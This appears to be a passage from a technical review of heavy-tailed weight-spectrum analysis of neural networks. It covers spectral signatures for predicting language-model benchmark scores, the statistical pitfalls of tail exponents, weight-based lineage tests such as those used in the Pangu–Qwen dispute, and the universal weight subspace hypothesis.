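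*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) tested the idea on hundreds of published models, mostly image classifiers. It used both the plain average of the exponents and a weighted version, which multiplies each exponent by the logarithm of its matrix's largest eigenvalue. Within three well-known series of image models, the weighted score followed accuracy closely, but in two of the three, the largest eigenvalue alone followed accuracy slightly better.

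The language models in that study show a further difficulty: Martin and colleagues had a score that ranked the models correctly, but they needed to know which model was better to choose that score. OpenAI's GPT and its smallest GPT-2 model have the same design, but GPT-2 had more and better training data. A lower score should indicate a better model, yet the weighted score was 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT-2. Martin and colleagues then looked at the exponents separately and found many unusually large ones in GPT, as the theory predicts for a poorly trained model.

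### From a weight matrix to an exponent

The calculation has four steps.

1. Form the correlation matrix WᵀW and find its eigenvalues, which are the squared singular values of W. Some papers divide by the number of rows, which makes no difference to the exponent.
2. Choose a cut-off, and treat only the eigenvalues above it as the tail.
3. Fit a power law to the tail.
4. Repeat this for every matrix and combine the results, usually by averaging over the layers.

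Zhang and colleagues put the cut-off at the middle of the list, so the largest half of the eigenvalues forms the tail. They then use the Hill estimator, a formula from 1975. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, λ₂ the next, and so on, and the tail contains k of them,

α = 1 + k / [ln(λ₁/λₖ₊₁) + … + ln(λₖ/λₖ₊₁)]

The matrix from the first section has singular values 4, 2, 2 and 1, and squaring them gives the eigenvalues 16, 4, 4 and 1. With k = 2, the logarithms are ln(16/4) = 1.39 and ln(4/4) = 0, so α = 1 + 2/1.39 = 2.44. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the ratios, so α stays the same.

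Martin and Mahoney's software instead tries many cut-offs, fits a power law above each by maximum likelihood, and keeps the cut-off whose fitted curve has the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the data.

Zhang and colleagues also skip the final averaging. A standard transformer layer in their study has seven weight matrices: four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward block. The model's spectral signature is a table of all the exponents, with a row for each matrix type and a column for each layer, so a 32-layer model has 224 numbers.

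To compare two signatures, they compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two rows of exponents for each matrix type, then average over the seven types. The score is high if the exponents rise and fall at the same depths in both models. If the models have different numbers of layers, the layers must be matched first, and Zhang and colleagues demonstrate one such matching on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

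Because the similarity score uses only the ranks of the exponents, it doesn't measure the overall heaviness of the tails, the quantity that matters most in Martin and Mahoney's theory. For example, adding 1 to every exponent in a model makes all its tails lighter but leaves its similarity to the original at exactly 1.

### Predicting benchmark scores

The 499 models come from a public leaderboard. Most belong to the Llama, Mistral, GPT and Pythia families, and they range from 19 million to 70 billion parameters. In each of 100 trials, Zhang and colleagues split the models at random into 249 with known benchmark scores and 250 to predict. They predicted each of the 250 with a weighted average of the scores of the three known models with the most similar signatures.

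They compared this with two methods that require running the models on text. Their implementation of EmbedLLM fits a linear regression to activations from the last layer. LLMDNA computes one general-purpose description of each model from its responses to 100 sample texts. The table gives the average error in points, on benchmarks scored from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Spectral signature | EmbedLLM | LLMDNA |
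|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 2.27 | 1.61 | 7.12 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.25 | 3.50 | 11.65 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 1.95 | 3.14 | 6.78 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.99 | 1.96 | 3.43 |

An error of 1.95 on MMLU is small, since the models' scores range from 23 to about 71. The signature was also the fastest to compute, taking 337 seconds for Llama 2 7B on one graphics card, compared with 2,633 for EmbedLLM and 5,393 for LLMDNA.

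The study gives less information about the correlation with benchmark scores. It reports that Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models are in the right order, was statistically significant in all 100 trials on every benchmark, but it does not report the size of tau. With 250 models, a tau of about 0.08 is already significant, so the correlation could be anywhere from very weak to strong. The low errors are better evidence that the predictions were useful.

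Many models on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of a few base models, so a random split puts close relatives on both sides. The method can then do well by using the exponents to find a model's relatives and copying their scores. This would work even if heavy tails were not a good sign and the exponents had no other connection with quality. A stronger test would hold out whole families and compare the results with a prediction from the parameter count alone.

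### Stability under later training

The signature identifies related models well because training after the main run hardly changes it. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, including those retrained on Chinese text, had similarity scores between 0.97 and 1.0. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.99 against their starting points. Zhang and colleagues followed a training run from the beginning and found that the pattern across layers settled after about 16,000 steps. Borodin and colleagues saw the same stability in OLMo 2 models.

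Larger changes to Llama 2 7B had mixed effects. Setting 30% or 50% of the weights to zero lowered the score to 0.89, and setting 70% to zero lowered it to 0.40. But adding random noise as large as the typical spread of the weights left the score at about 0.98. Noise that large would probably badly damage a model's predictions, so a signature that barely changes in response is well suited to tracing a model's origin but not to judging how well the model still works.

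A signature that barely changes during fine-tuning is hard to use for ranking. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's MMLU score by six points and leaves its signature 99% similar. Any information the signature contains about those six points must be in the remaining differences. The gain may instead lie in the singular vectors, which no exponent describes, as with the OLMo 2 models' mathematics.

The scores for models with no shared training are more relevant to whether separate runs reach similar solutions. Llama 2 7B scored 0.60 to 0.77 against Mistral, Qwen 1.5, Llama 3.1 and two OpenLLaMA models, and 0.92 against the original Llama 7B. The last score is higher than its score against a version of Llama 2 with 30% of the weights removed.

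Separately trained models can thus have exponents that rise and fall at similar depths, perhaps especially when they share a design and a training recipe. But exponents tend to change gradually with depth, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent comparisons, and two curves that both rise at the end will correlate for that reason alone. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pair of models. Pangu-Pro-MoE, derived from Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 0.91 against its source but only 0.04 against Llama 2 13B.

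### Within families and across them

Zhang and colleagues also tested predictions within two families, using fine-tuned versions of Llama 13B and Llama 2 13B that beat their base models by more than five points. The agreement between predicted and actual rankings was statistically significant in seven of eight cases, all except MMLU for Llama 2 13B. The published values must be p-values, since they include 0.8347 for that exception and 0.0004 for a success, so the strength of the correlations is again unknown. This is some evidence that the predictions work within families, but only from two closely related ones. Fine-tuned models within a family can also be closely related to each other, such as versions trained on similar instructions.

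None of this tests whether a smaller exponent means a better model. The evidence for that comes mostly from image classifiers and depends heavily on which models are compared. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021) analysed two sets of classifiers, about 150 in total, that varied in depth, batch size, dropout and weight decay. Among models of the same depth, a lower average exponent went with higher accuracy, as predicted. In one of the two sets, however, the relation reversed when models of different depths were pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Language model families differ in depth and much else, so pooling them carries the same risk.

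Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), including Mahoney, later found in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* that even the trend within groups is unreliable. They computed rank correlations with accuracy on the image benchmark ImageNet, both for the older published weights that Martin and colleagues had used and for the weights available in May 2026. The theory predicts all these correlations to be negative.

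| Image models | Exponent, older weights | Weighted exponent, older weights | Exponent, newer weights | Weighted exponent, newer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.00 | −1.00 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| ResNet | −0.70 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| All groups pooled | 0.54 | −0.87 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The single groups are small, and the pooled rows cover different sets of models, so the exact values matter little. But the plain exponent has the wrong sign in both pooled comparisons, and the weighted exponent worked very well on the older weights but fails on the newer ones.

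Wilson and colleagues propose a replacement derived from Bayesian statistics, the free energy, which uses only the final layer's weights. At its best setting, it depends on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues to their geometric mean, and lower is better. For the eigenvalues 16, 4, 4 and 1, the means are 6.25 and 4, a ratio of 1.56. The ratio is lowest, at 1, when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a heavier tail does not necessarily improve the score.

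Its correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across the newer image models, excluding vision transformers and models with dropout, for which it failed. Within language model families, the correlation was −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen 3.5 models. With only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The models in each family also differ in size, and ranking them by size would probably predict their scores at least as well.

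### The cut-off

The fitted exponent α depends on where the tail begins. For the eigenvalues 16, 4, 4 and 1, α is 1.72 if the tail contains one eigenvalue, 2.44 if it contains two, and 1.54 if it contains three. The weight matrices of real models have thousands of eigenvalues, so α varies less erratically, but it still depends on the starting point.

The meaning of an exponent also depends on the cut-off. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, fitting the largest half of the eigenvalues of a large random square matrix gives a Hill exponent of about 2.1. Martin and Mahoney would expect a value that close to 2 from an excellent layer, but this matrix is untrained and its eigenvalues don't follow a power law. Their range of good values therefore doesn't apply to exponents fitted with the half-way cut-off.

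Searching for the best cut-off avoids this problem but has others. Martin and colleagues report that the maximum likelihood fit works very well for exponents between 2 and 4 but becomes imprecise outside that range. Martin and Mahoney leave layers with an exponent of 8 or more out of the average, since these fit poorly or look random. Exponents of 3, 3 and 7.9 average 4.6, but if the last layer gets slightly worse and its exponent rises to 8.1, the average drops to 3.

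Zhang and colleagues defend the fixed cut-off on practical grounds. They acknowledge that more principled estimators exist, but found the Hill estimator more stable and easier to apply to large collections. This defence is reasonable for comparing models, as long as everyone uses the same rule, but it does not justify treating a single exponent as a measure of quality.

### The shape of the matrix

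*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (Hu, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a matrix's shape biases the exponent even before training. The eigenvalues of an elongated random matrix span a narrower range, which raises the fitted exponent. With the half-way cut-off, the exponent is about 2.1 for a random 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, as above, and about 3.5 for a random 1,024 by 4,096 matrix. These are the shapes of the key matrices in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, respectively. An exponent of 2.85, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example from Llama 3.1, would be above the random value for the square shape and below it for the elongated one.

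Hu and colleagues address this by cutting each matrix into overlapping blocks of one fixed shape, pooling the blocks' eigenvalues, and fitting a single exponent to the pool. They tested the method on image networks with random weights, where every layer is equally untrained. The usual method gave some layers much higher exponents than others, while the block method gave all layers nearly equal exponents.

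They also used the exponents to decide how many weights to remove from each layer of LLaMA 7B. After they removed 80% of all weights, perplexity was 79.4 with the block method and 96.0 without it. But perplexity ranged from 79.4 to 99.2 across the 16 combinations of block size and number of blocks they tried, so a poor choice of these settings could remove the benefit.

Splitting a matrix into blocks also loses an invariance that made spectra attractive for comparing models. Rotating the residual stream leaves the singular values of a whole matrix unchanged, but it can change those of a block that contains only some of the stream's coordinates. Reordering the neurons of a feed-forward layer also changes which of them fall into the same block.

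Zhang and colleagues fit whole matrices, but this bias affects their similarity score less than it would affect an average exponent. All matrices of one type in a model normally have the same shape, so shape mostly shifts the whole row of exponents up or down, and ranking the exponents removes that shift.

### Optimisers, weight decay and training recipes

Exponents also depend on how a model was trained. Hodgkinson and Mahoney's *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) links optimiser settings, such as batch size, to heavy tails in the probability distribution of the weights, but does not prove the corresponding result for eigenvalues. In the contest models, both the weights and their exponents varied with batch size and weight decay.

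A defender of the theory can argue that the exponent should respond to these settings because they also affect a model's quality. This is reasonable when the design is fixed and one setting varies, but less convincing across families, where a developer's choice of optimiser may change the spectrum more than it changes quality. The ResNet results are a reason for caution. Both sets of weights used the same architectures, but the correlation between exponent and accuracy changed sign in the newer set, which came from more heavily tuned training.

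Some developers may use the exponent to set learning rates during training. *Asymmetric Looped Transformers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted exponents to the largest half of each matrix's eigenvalues and gave matrices with higher exponents a learning rate up to five times the base rate. These rates were updated during the first fifth of training. The exponents of a model trained this way partly reflect the learning-rate rule, so they are poor independent evidence of how well training went.

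### Changing the spectrum without changing the model

The most basic objection is that two models can compute the same function and have different weight spectra. Most transformers multiply each coordinate of a normalised vector by a learned gain before the next matrix acts on it. Multiplying each column of that matrix by the corresponding gain, then setting every gain to 1, generally changes the matrix's spectrum but not what the model computes.

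Suppose the gains are 10 and 1 and the next matrix is the 2 by 2 identity. The gains turn the normalised vector (3, 2) into (30, 2), which the identity matrix leaves unchanged. Folding the gains into the matrix puts 10 and 1 on its diagonal and gives the same output, but the singular values change from 1 and 1 to 10 and 1. Stable rank falls from 2 to 1.01. With one eigenvalue in the tail, the Hill exponent falls from infinity to 1.22.

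The same trick works for feed-forward neurons. In the gated design that Llama, Qwen and Gemma use, each neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the input. One passes through a non-linear function first, while the other comes directly from the up projection. Multiplying a neuron's weights in the up projection by 10 and dividing its weights in the down projection by 10 therefore leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. If a block has two neurons and both projections are identity matrices, doing this to the first neuron gives the up projection singular values of 10 and 1, and the down projection 1 and 0.1.

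In an ungated block, the rescaling is exact for any positive factor if the non-linear function is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. It is not exact for GELU, the smoother function used in GPT-2 and Pythia. Model families therefore differ in how freely their weights can vary without changing what the model computes.

Attention heads have even more freedom, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between a head's value and output matrices can change both matrices' spectra without changing their product.

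Zhang and colleagues checked that their signature survives changes that preserve the model's output, but they tested only two kinds. They multiplied one whole matrix by a factor and divided its partner by the same factor, and they reordered the neurons in feed-forward blocks. Neither change affects the ratios between a matrix's eigenvalues, so the similarity necessarily stayed at 1. They did not test folding in unequal gains or rescaling single neurons, which change those ratios.

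Nobody rescales neurons before publishing a model. Weight decay shrinks all the weights it applies to, so among equivalent versions of a model, training favours those where a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have similar lengths. This may be why exponents are comparable among models trained with the same recipe. But model families differ in how strong their weight decay is and whether it applies to the gains, so a large factor may be in the gains of one model and in the weight matrix of another.

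A fair comparison across families therefore requires first putting every model into the same form. One workable convention is to fold each normalisation gain into all the matrices that multiply the normalised vector, and then rescale each neuron, where its design permits, so that its weight vectors in the up and down projections have equal lengths. The folding comes first because it changes these lengths. For attention, the spectra would be those of each head's value–output product and query–key product, with the latter taken at zero distance between tokens if the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys. The cut-off and the treatment of matrix shape also have to be the same for every model. Other conventions would give different exponents, but any of them should give the same score to two copies of a model that differ only by these rescalings.

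## What weights reveal about a model's ancestry

Fine-tuning changes a model's weight spectra so little that Zhang and colleagues could recognise a model's relatives from its tail exponents alone. Other researchers use this stability to test whether a developer trained a model from scratch or started from someone else's published weights. Credit and licensing can depend on the answer. Ancestry also matters when comparing models, because similarities between two models with a common ancestor are not evidence that separate training runs reach the same solution.

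### The Intrinsic Fingerprint and the Pangu dispute

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, proposed a very simple lineage test. They compute the standard deviation of all the entries in a layer's query matrix, which gives one number per layer, and do the same for the key, value and attention output matrices. They shift and rescale each of the four lists to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, compute the Pearson correlation between matching lists from two models, and average the four correlations. (The rescaling lets them plot the curves together but has no effect on the correlations.)

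When two models have different numbers of layers, a matched-depth comparison stretches the shorter list of per-layer values by linear interpolation. For example, the values 2, 4 and 3 from a three-layer model become 2, 3, 4, 3.5 and 3 for comparison with a five-layer model.

The standard deviation of a matrix's entries summarizes its spectrum. If the entries average zero, their standard deviation times the square root of the number of entries equals the matrix's Frobenius norm, which depends only on the singular values. The test therefore measures how the norm changes from layer to layer but does not measure the shape of each spectrum.

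Yoon and colleagues applied the test to Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Huawei's documentation describes training on 13 trillion tokens. Yoon and colleagues allege that Huawei upcycled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B instead of starting from scratch, meaning that it copied Qwen's feed-forward blocks to make the experts and then trained the model further. The correlations between the two models were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output, an average of 0.927. Most correlations among the twelve models they compared were between 0.3 and 0.7.

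Zhang and colleagues list Pangu Pro MoE as a derivative of Qwen 2.5 14B, but Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied in July 2025 that it had based the model on further training of another company's model. Because the model's origin is disputed, the similarity score of 0.91 that Zhang and colleagues report is further evidence about the dispute and can't be used to check their method against a known answer.

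The curves of unrelated models can easily correlate, because matrix sizes, like tail exponents, usually change gradually with depth. The test is also easy to defeat. Doubling a layer's value matrix and halving its output matrix moves that layer's points on both curves without affecting the model's behaviour. Someone hiding a copied model could do this with a different factor in each layer, so a low score does not rule out descent.

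As further evidence, Yoon and colleagues show that the curves for the feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also nearly coincide. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba openly upcycled from Qwen-1.8B, has attention curves that closely follow those of its source. How much a correlation of 0.927 adds to this evidence depends on how high unrelated models score.

### How high unrelated models score

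Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested several lineage methods on 57 pairs of models: 27 from different developers with no common ancestor, 10 of different sizes from one series, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B, and 20 in which one model was a fine-tuned version of the other. They then added a little random noise to every model and repeated the tests, for a total of 114 pairs.

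Their own method, Trace, computes the Frobenius norm of every matrix, then stretches and correlates the lists as Yoon and colleagues do. They also ran AWM, a 2025 method that aligns two models' coordinates and matches their layers, then compares the attention weights directly using CKA. The table gives the lowest and highest score in each group, without noise.

| Relation | Pairs | Yoon and colleagues' test | Trace | AWM |
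|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 27 | 0.48 to 0.96 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.000 to 0.008 |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.57 to 0.99 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.001 to 0.667 |
| Same starting weights | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

Pangu and Qwen's correlation of 0.927 on Yoon and colleagues' test is not strong evidence of copying, because unrelated models can score about as high. Chen and colleagues' table gives scores on this test for 27 unrelated pairs. The highest is 0.956, for Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek LLM 7B. If the scores are plain correlations, five of these pairs score higher than Pangu and Qwen. If they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in Chen and colleagues' plots, 0.956 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91, just below 0.927.

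It is also lower than the score of every pair with the same starting weights. This does not clear Huawei, because those models had gone through ordinary fine-tuning, not trillions of tokens of further training. The available evidence, especially the match in the feed-forward matrices, makes a link between Pangu and Qwen plausible but does not prove it.

Trace separates unrelated pairs from same-series pairs better than Yoon and colleagues' test does, probably mainly because it also includes the feed-forward matrices, whose norms apparently follow less similar curves in unrelated models. Its use of more of the spectrum is probably not the reason. All matrices of one type in a model normally have the same shape, so their Frobenius norms are a fixed multiple of their standard deviations and give the same correlation. The two methods are therefore practically identical for the attention matrices.

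Chen and colleagues measure this separation by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen same-series pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5. They report 0.850 for Trace, 0.655 for Yoon and colleagues' test and 0.256 for AWM. They do not state a false-positive rate, but readers can calculate it from their table for any threshold. If a Trace score above 0.5 is taken to indicate a common series, three of the 27 unrelated pairs are false positives and one of the ten same-series pairs is missed. This false-positive rate is very uncertain, partly because the 27 unrelated pairs come from only eight models.

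Some of the reported results also conflict with the table. Half of the same-series pairs have higher AWM scores than every unrelated pair, so the AUC for AWM cannot be below 0.5. The AUCs calculated from the table without noise are about 0.96 for Trace, 0.67 for Yoon and colleagues' test and 0.72 for AWM.

The noise results are also odd. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as stable, but the Trace score for Gemma 2B and 7B fell from 0.617 to 0.029 when noise was added. They report that the noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001. Noise that small would change the Frobenius norm of a matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 0.02 by about one part in 80,000. The drop is more likely to come from a calculation error than from the noise.

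### Size and direction

AWM's low scores for same-series pairs are correct for a lineage test, although Chen and colleagues treat them as a weakness. Meta trained Llama 2 7B and 13B separately with much the same recipe, so neither descends from the other. The pair scores 0.984 on Yoon and colleagues' test, well above the score for Pangu and Qwen, but only 0.012 on AWM. The sizes of the matrices thus reflect the shared recipe, and the directions of the weights show that the models have no common ancestor.

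Among same-series pairs, only Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B have a high AWM score, at 0.667. The next highest is 0.084. This suggests that Mistral AI may have started training Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, from the weights of Mistral 7B or a close relative.

Comparing directions gives such a clear answer because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates. The 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can be written as a single vector. Two unrelated vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002, so even a score of 0.05 would be overwhelming evidence of a common origin. Copying is therefore easy to detect because of the same arbitrary coordinates that make it hard to compare what two models have learned. Upcycling leaves the shapes of the attention matrices unchanged, so if the allegation about Pangu is true, it should be possible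 to compare them directly. That would be far more decisive than a correlation between standard deviations.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared lineage tests on models from seven families, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions. Most tests covered 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs of models, while PCS covered slightly fewer because it could not handle one type of compressed model. Every test counted a score of at least 0.5 as a sign of common origin.

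| Test | What it compares | Average score of unrelated pairs | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights, entry by entry | 0.034 | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering does not affect | 0.003 | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Activations, using CKA | 0.728 | 100% | 0% |
| TrFP | How much each layer changes the residual stream | 0.248 | 100% | 100% |

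The two tests based on weights produced no false positives but missed some descendants. PCS gave scores near zero for versions of Llama 2 7B with whole parts of the network removed, because the remaining entries no longer lined up. REEF classified every unrelated pair as related. Models with no common ancestor can evidently have similar enough activations to pass its threshold, so comparing activations with CKA is a poor test of descent. TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own method, also uses activations but records only the lengths of the changes each layer makes, so it needs no shared coordinates.

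Someone who copies a model can also defeat an entry-by-entry comparison by reordering the model's coordinates. AWM counters this by finding the best alignment before it compares the weights. GhostSpec, a method from 2026, needs no alignment of coordinates because it builds its fingerprint from the singular values of combined attention matrices, which reordering does not change. It also matches up the layers of models with different depths. AWM therefore tests whether two models' weights point in the same directions, while GhostSpec tests whether their attention spectra are alike. Separately trained models can have similar spectra when they share a training recipe, so GhostSpec's threshold needs testing on pairs such as Llama 2 7B and 13B.

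### Singular vectors need shared coordinates

Trace gives nearly every fine-tuned model a score of about 0.998 against its starting point, so it cannot measure how far the model has moved. To measure that, Chen and colleagues compare singular vectors. They take the 256 leading output directions of a matrix in each model and calculate how closely the spaces spanned by the two sets match. This gives 256 cosines, one for each principal angle between the spaces. For example, two planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so one of their two cosines is 1 and the other depends on the angle at which the planes meet.

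Chen and colleagues average the three smallest cosines in each layer, then average the three layers with the lowest results, and finally average over the types of matrix. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the Alpaca collection of 52,000 instructions and on parts of it:

| Share of Alpaca used | Trace | Singular vector score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| 25% | 0.998 | 0.935 |
| 50% | 0.998 | 0.903 |
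| 100% | 0.998 | 0.889 |

Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B scored only 0.208 against its base model, but Trace still gave 0.999. This agrees with Borodin and colleagues' finding that later training changes singular vectors much more than singular values.

However, a low score does not necessarily mean the model has learned a lot. Rounding the weights of Qwen2.5-7B to four bits involves no training, but gives a score of 0.357. The score uses only the least aligned directions, which are easy to disturb. If the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change can swap their directions and push one out of the set. When Chen and colleagues averaged 20 cosines instead of three, the score for the full Alpaca set rose from 0.889 to 0.979.

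This comparison works only because a fine-tuned model keeps its ancestor's coordinates. Reordering the coordinates of a copy's residual stream doesn't change its outputs or singular values, but it makes the leading directions of the matrices that write to the stream look unrelated to the original's. If the width is 4,096, the squared cosines between two unrelated sets of 256 directions average 256/4,096, or 0.06. Two separately trained models would score about as low even if they had learned the same features.

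### DOCS, and why CKA suits weights poorly

Layers of the same model all read from and write to the same residual stream, so researchers can compare their weights directly. Min and Wang (2025), in *DOCS*, developed a measure for this purpose. They treat a weight matrix as a collection of vectors, such as the input weights of each feed-forward neuron, and compare two layers as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every vector in one layer and every vector in the other.
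2. For each vector, keep its best match in the other layer, ignoring signs.
3. Fit a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for maximum values, to the best matches in each direction, and average the two fitted locations.

The score is between 0 and 1. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, because each vector can match any vector in the other layer. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neighbouring layers had the most similar up projections. Layers 7 to 12 formed a cluster, with scores about twice as high as elsewhere.

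Min and Wang needed a new measure partly because similar activations do not imply similar weights. The residual stream gives neighbouring layers similar activations even if their weights are unrelated.

Applying CKA to the weights themselves does not solve the problem. Min and Wang prove that linear CKA, the usual form, gives a score of 1 for any two orthogonal matrices of the same size, meaning square matrices whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1. This happens because the Gram matrix XXᵀ of any orthogonal matrix is the identity. For example, CKA between the 2×2 identity matrix and a 45-degree rotation is 1, whereas DOCS gives 0.71.

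Few trained weight matrices are exactly orthogonal, but random matrices have a milder version of the same problem. In the Gram matrix of a random square matrix, the diagonal entries account for about half of the sum of squares, and the diagonals of two such Gram matrices are nearly proportional. CKA between two unrelated random square matrices is therefore about 0.5. For random matrices with the shape of Llama 3.1 8B's up projection, with one column per neuron, it is about 0.78. Two layers' weights can therefore have a high CKA score even if training has not made them alike.

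Weights are also harder to compare across models than activations. When CKA compares activations, the rows of both tables correspond to the same texts. The rows of a weight matrix correspond to internal coordinates, so row 7 in one model has no counterpart in another. AWM therefore has to align the coordinates before using CKA. DOCS has the same limitation, because the cosine between two neurons' weight vectors is meaningless unless both vectors refer to the same residual stream.

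### The universal weight subspace

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) argue that networks with the same architecture converge to the same few weight directions in each layer, regardless of their starting weights, task or data. This claim is much stronger than any in the lineage studies. If it is correct, separately trained models have much more in common than similar singular values.

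To find these directions, they take the same weight matrix, such as the query matrix of layer 10, from every model in a collection. They subtract an average, place the matrices side by side, and compute the singular value decomposition of the resulting very wide matrix. Its leading left singular vectors are the directions that account for most of the variation in the collection. They keep enough of them to explain a chosen share of the variation and approximate each model's matrix Wₘ as

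Wₘ ≈ M + U Uᵀ(Wₘ − M)

M is the average and the columns of U are the shared directions, so only the coefficients Uᵀ(Wₘ − M) are specific to each model. Kaushik and colleagues sometimes apply the same procedure to the columns and rows of a matrix together.

They report results for three large collections of transformers:

- **500 adapters for Mistral 7B Instruct.** An adapter is a small trained addition to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Most of the variation between the adapters lay in 16 or fewer directions in every layer.
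- **About 500 vision transformers.** These models classify images. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt several of them from 16 shared directions per layer. Accuracy was 94.1% for models from the collection, compared with 94.4% for the originals, and 87.8% for models left out of it, compared with 91.3%.
- **50 Llama 3 8B models.** A small number of directions again explained most of the variation.

A weakness of all three collections is that the models in each may have inherited their shared directions from a common ancestor. The 500 adapters belong to one base model, and Kaushik and colleagues describe the 50 Llama models as fine-tuned. They refer to the vision transformers as pretrained with varying initialisations, but list them under the heading "Finetuned Models" and name a single checkpoint, vit-base-patch16-224.

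Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix by an amount whose Frobenius norm is 1% of the original's, in a different direction for each model. The inherited part then makes up 99.99% of the sum of squares, so models that learned nothing in common would still appear almost identical.

Subtracting an average does not necessarily remove the inherited part of the weights. When Kaushik and colleagues decompose only one dimension of a matrix, they subtract a single number for each row or column, which leaves most of the original checkpoint in the data. When they decompose both dimensions, the average is close to the checkpoint itself, but they add it back to rebuild the model. Either way, the rebuilt vision transformers contain much of the original checkpoint. The procedure also leaves out the first and last layers, so each rebuilt model presumably keeps its own trained classifier. Measuring what the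 shared directions contribute would require comparing each one to the original checkpoint with the same classifier attached.

The adapters are better evidence because they contain only the changes to the base model. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine tasks they had left out of the collection and measured ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer.

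| Adapters used to find the shared directions | ROUGE-L on nine new tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, not rebuilt | 73.7 |

The directions derived from 450 adapters are useful for new tasks, and using the leftover directions instead gave much worse results. So the adapters share something beyond the base model's fixed weights.

However, common descent can also explain why the changes are similar. A gradient step on a matrix adds directions taken from its input activations. All 500 adapters began with the same model, so a given text initially produced the same activations for each of them. The adapters' starting values may also contribute. A standard adapter is the product of two narrow matrices, one of which starts at zero and the other at random values. If the adapters began with the same random values, they would share directions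 that came from those values rather than from training.

### Models trained from scratch

Kaushik and colleagues also studied some networks without a common ancestor. They trained nine ResNet-50 image classifiers from scratch on different datasets. On tasks left out of the collection, networks rebuilt from shared directions averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals. They also rebuilt 20 small networks that generate three-dimensional shapes, each trained from scratch on a single shape. These results are harder to explain by common ancestry, at least if each network had its own random starting weights, but neither type of network is a transformer.

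Image networks also share some coordinates from the start. A first-layer filter is a small pattern of pixels, and the pixels are the same for every network, so two networks that both learn to detect vertical edges will have filters that look alike. In deeper layers, the positions within a filter still correspond, but the channels do not. A transformer's residual stream has no such shared coordinates.

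Independently trained transformers cannot all share a small set of directions in the residual stream. Reordering the stream's coordinates throughout a trained model gives an equally good model with different directions. Standard random starting weights and the usual training algorithms don't favour any particular order, so training from scratch is equally likely to produce any of these versions. Sixteen directions are far too few to cover them all. At most, separate training runs could share directions after their coordinates are aligned, and Kaushik and colleagues do not align them.

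Their mathematical analysis is compatible with this objection. It treats weights and learned functions as equivalent only in an idealised case where all the models start from the same pretrained weights, and they say that the analysis does not prove universality. They also use the tail exponent to judge which collections are good enough to analyse, although it is an unreliable guide to model quality.

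A direct test would use two base models with the same architecture but separate training, such as Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B. One could find the directions shared by fine-tuned versions of the first and use them to rebuild fine-tuned versions of the second. If this failed in the original coordinates but worked after aligning the two models, it would be good evidence that the two training runs had reached similar solutions. If it failed both ways, common descent would be the better explanation for the shared directions.

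### Recipe and descent as rival explanations

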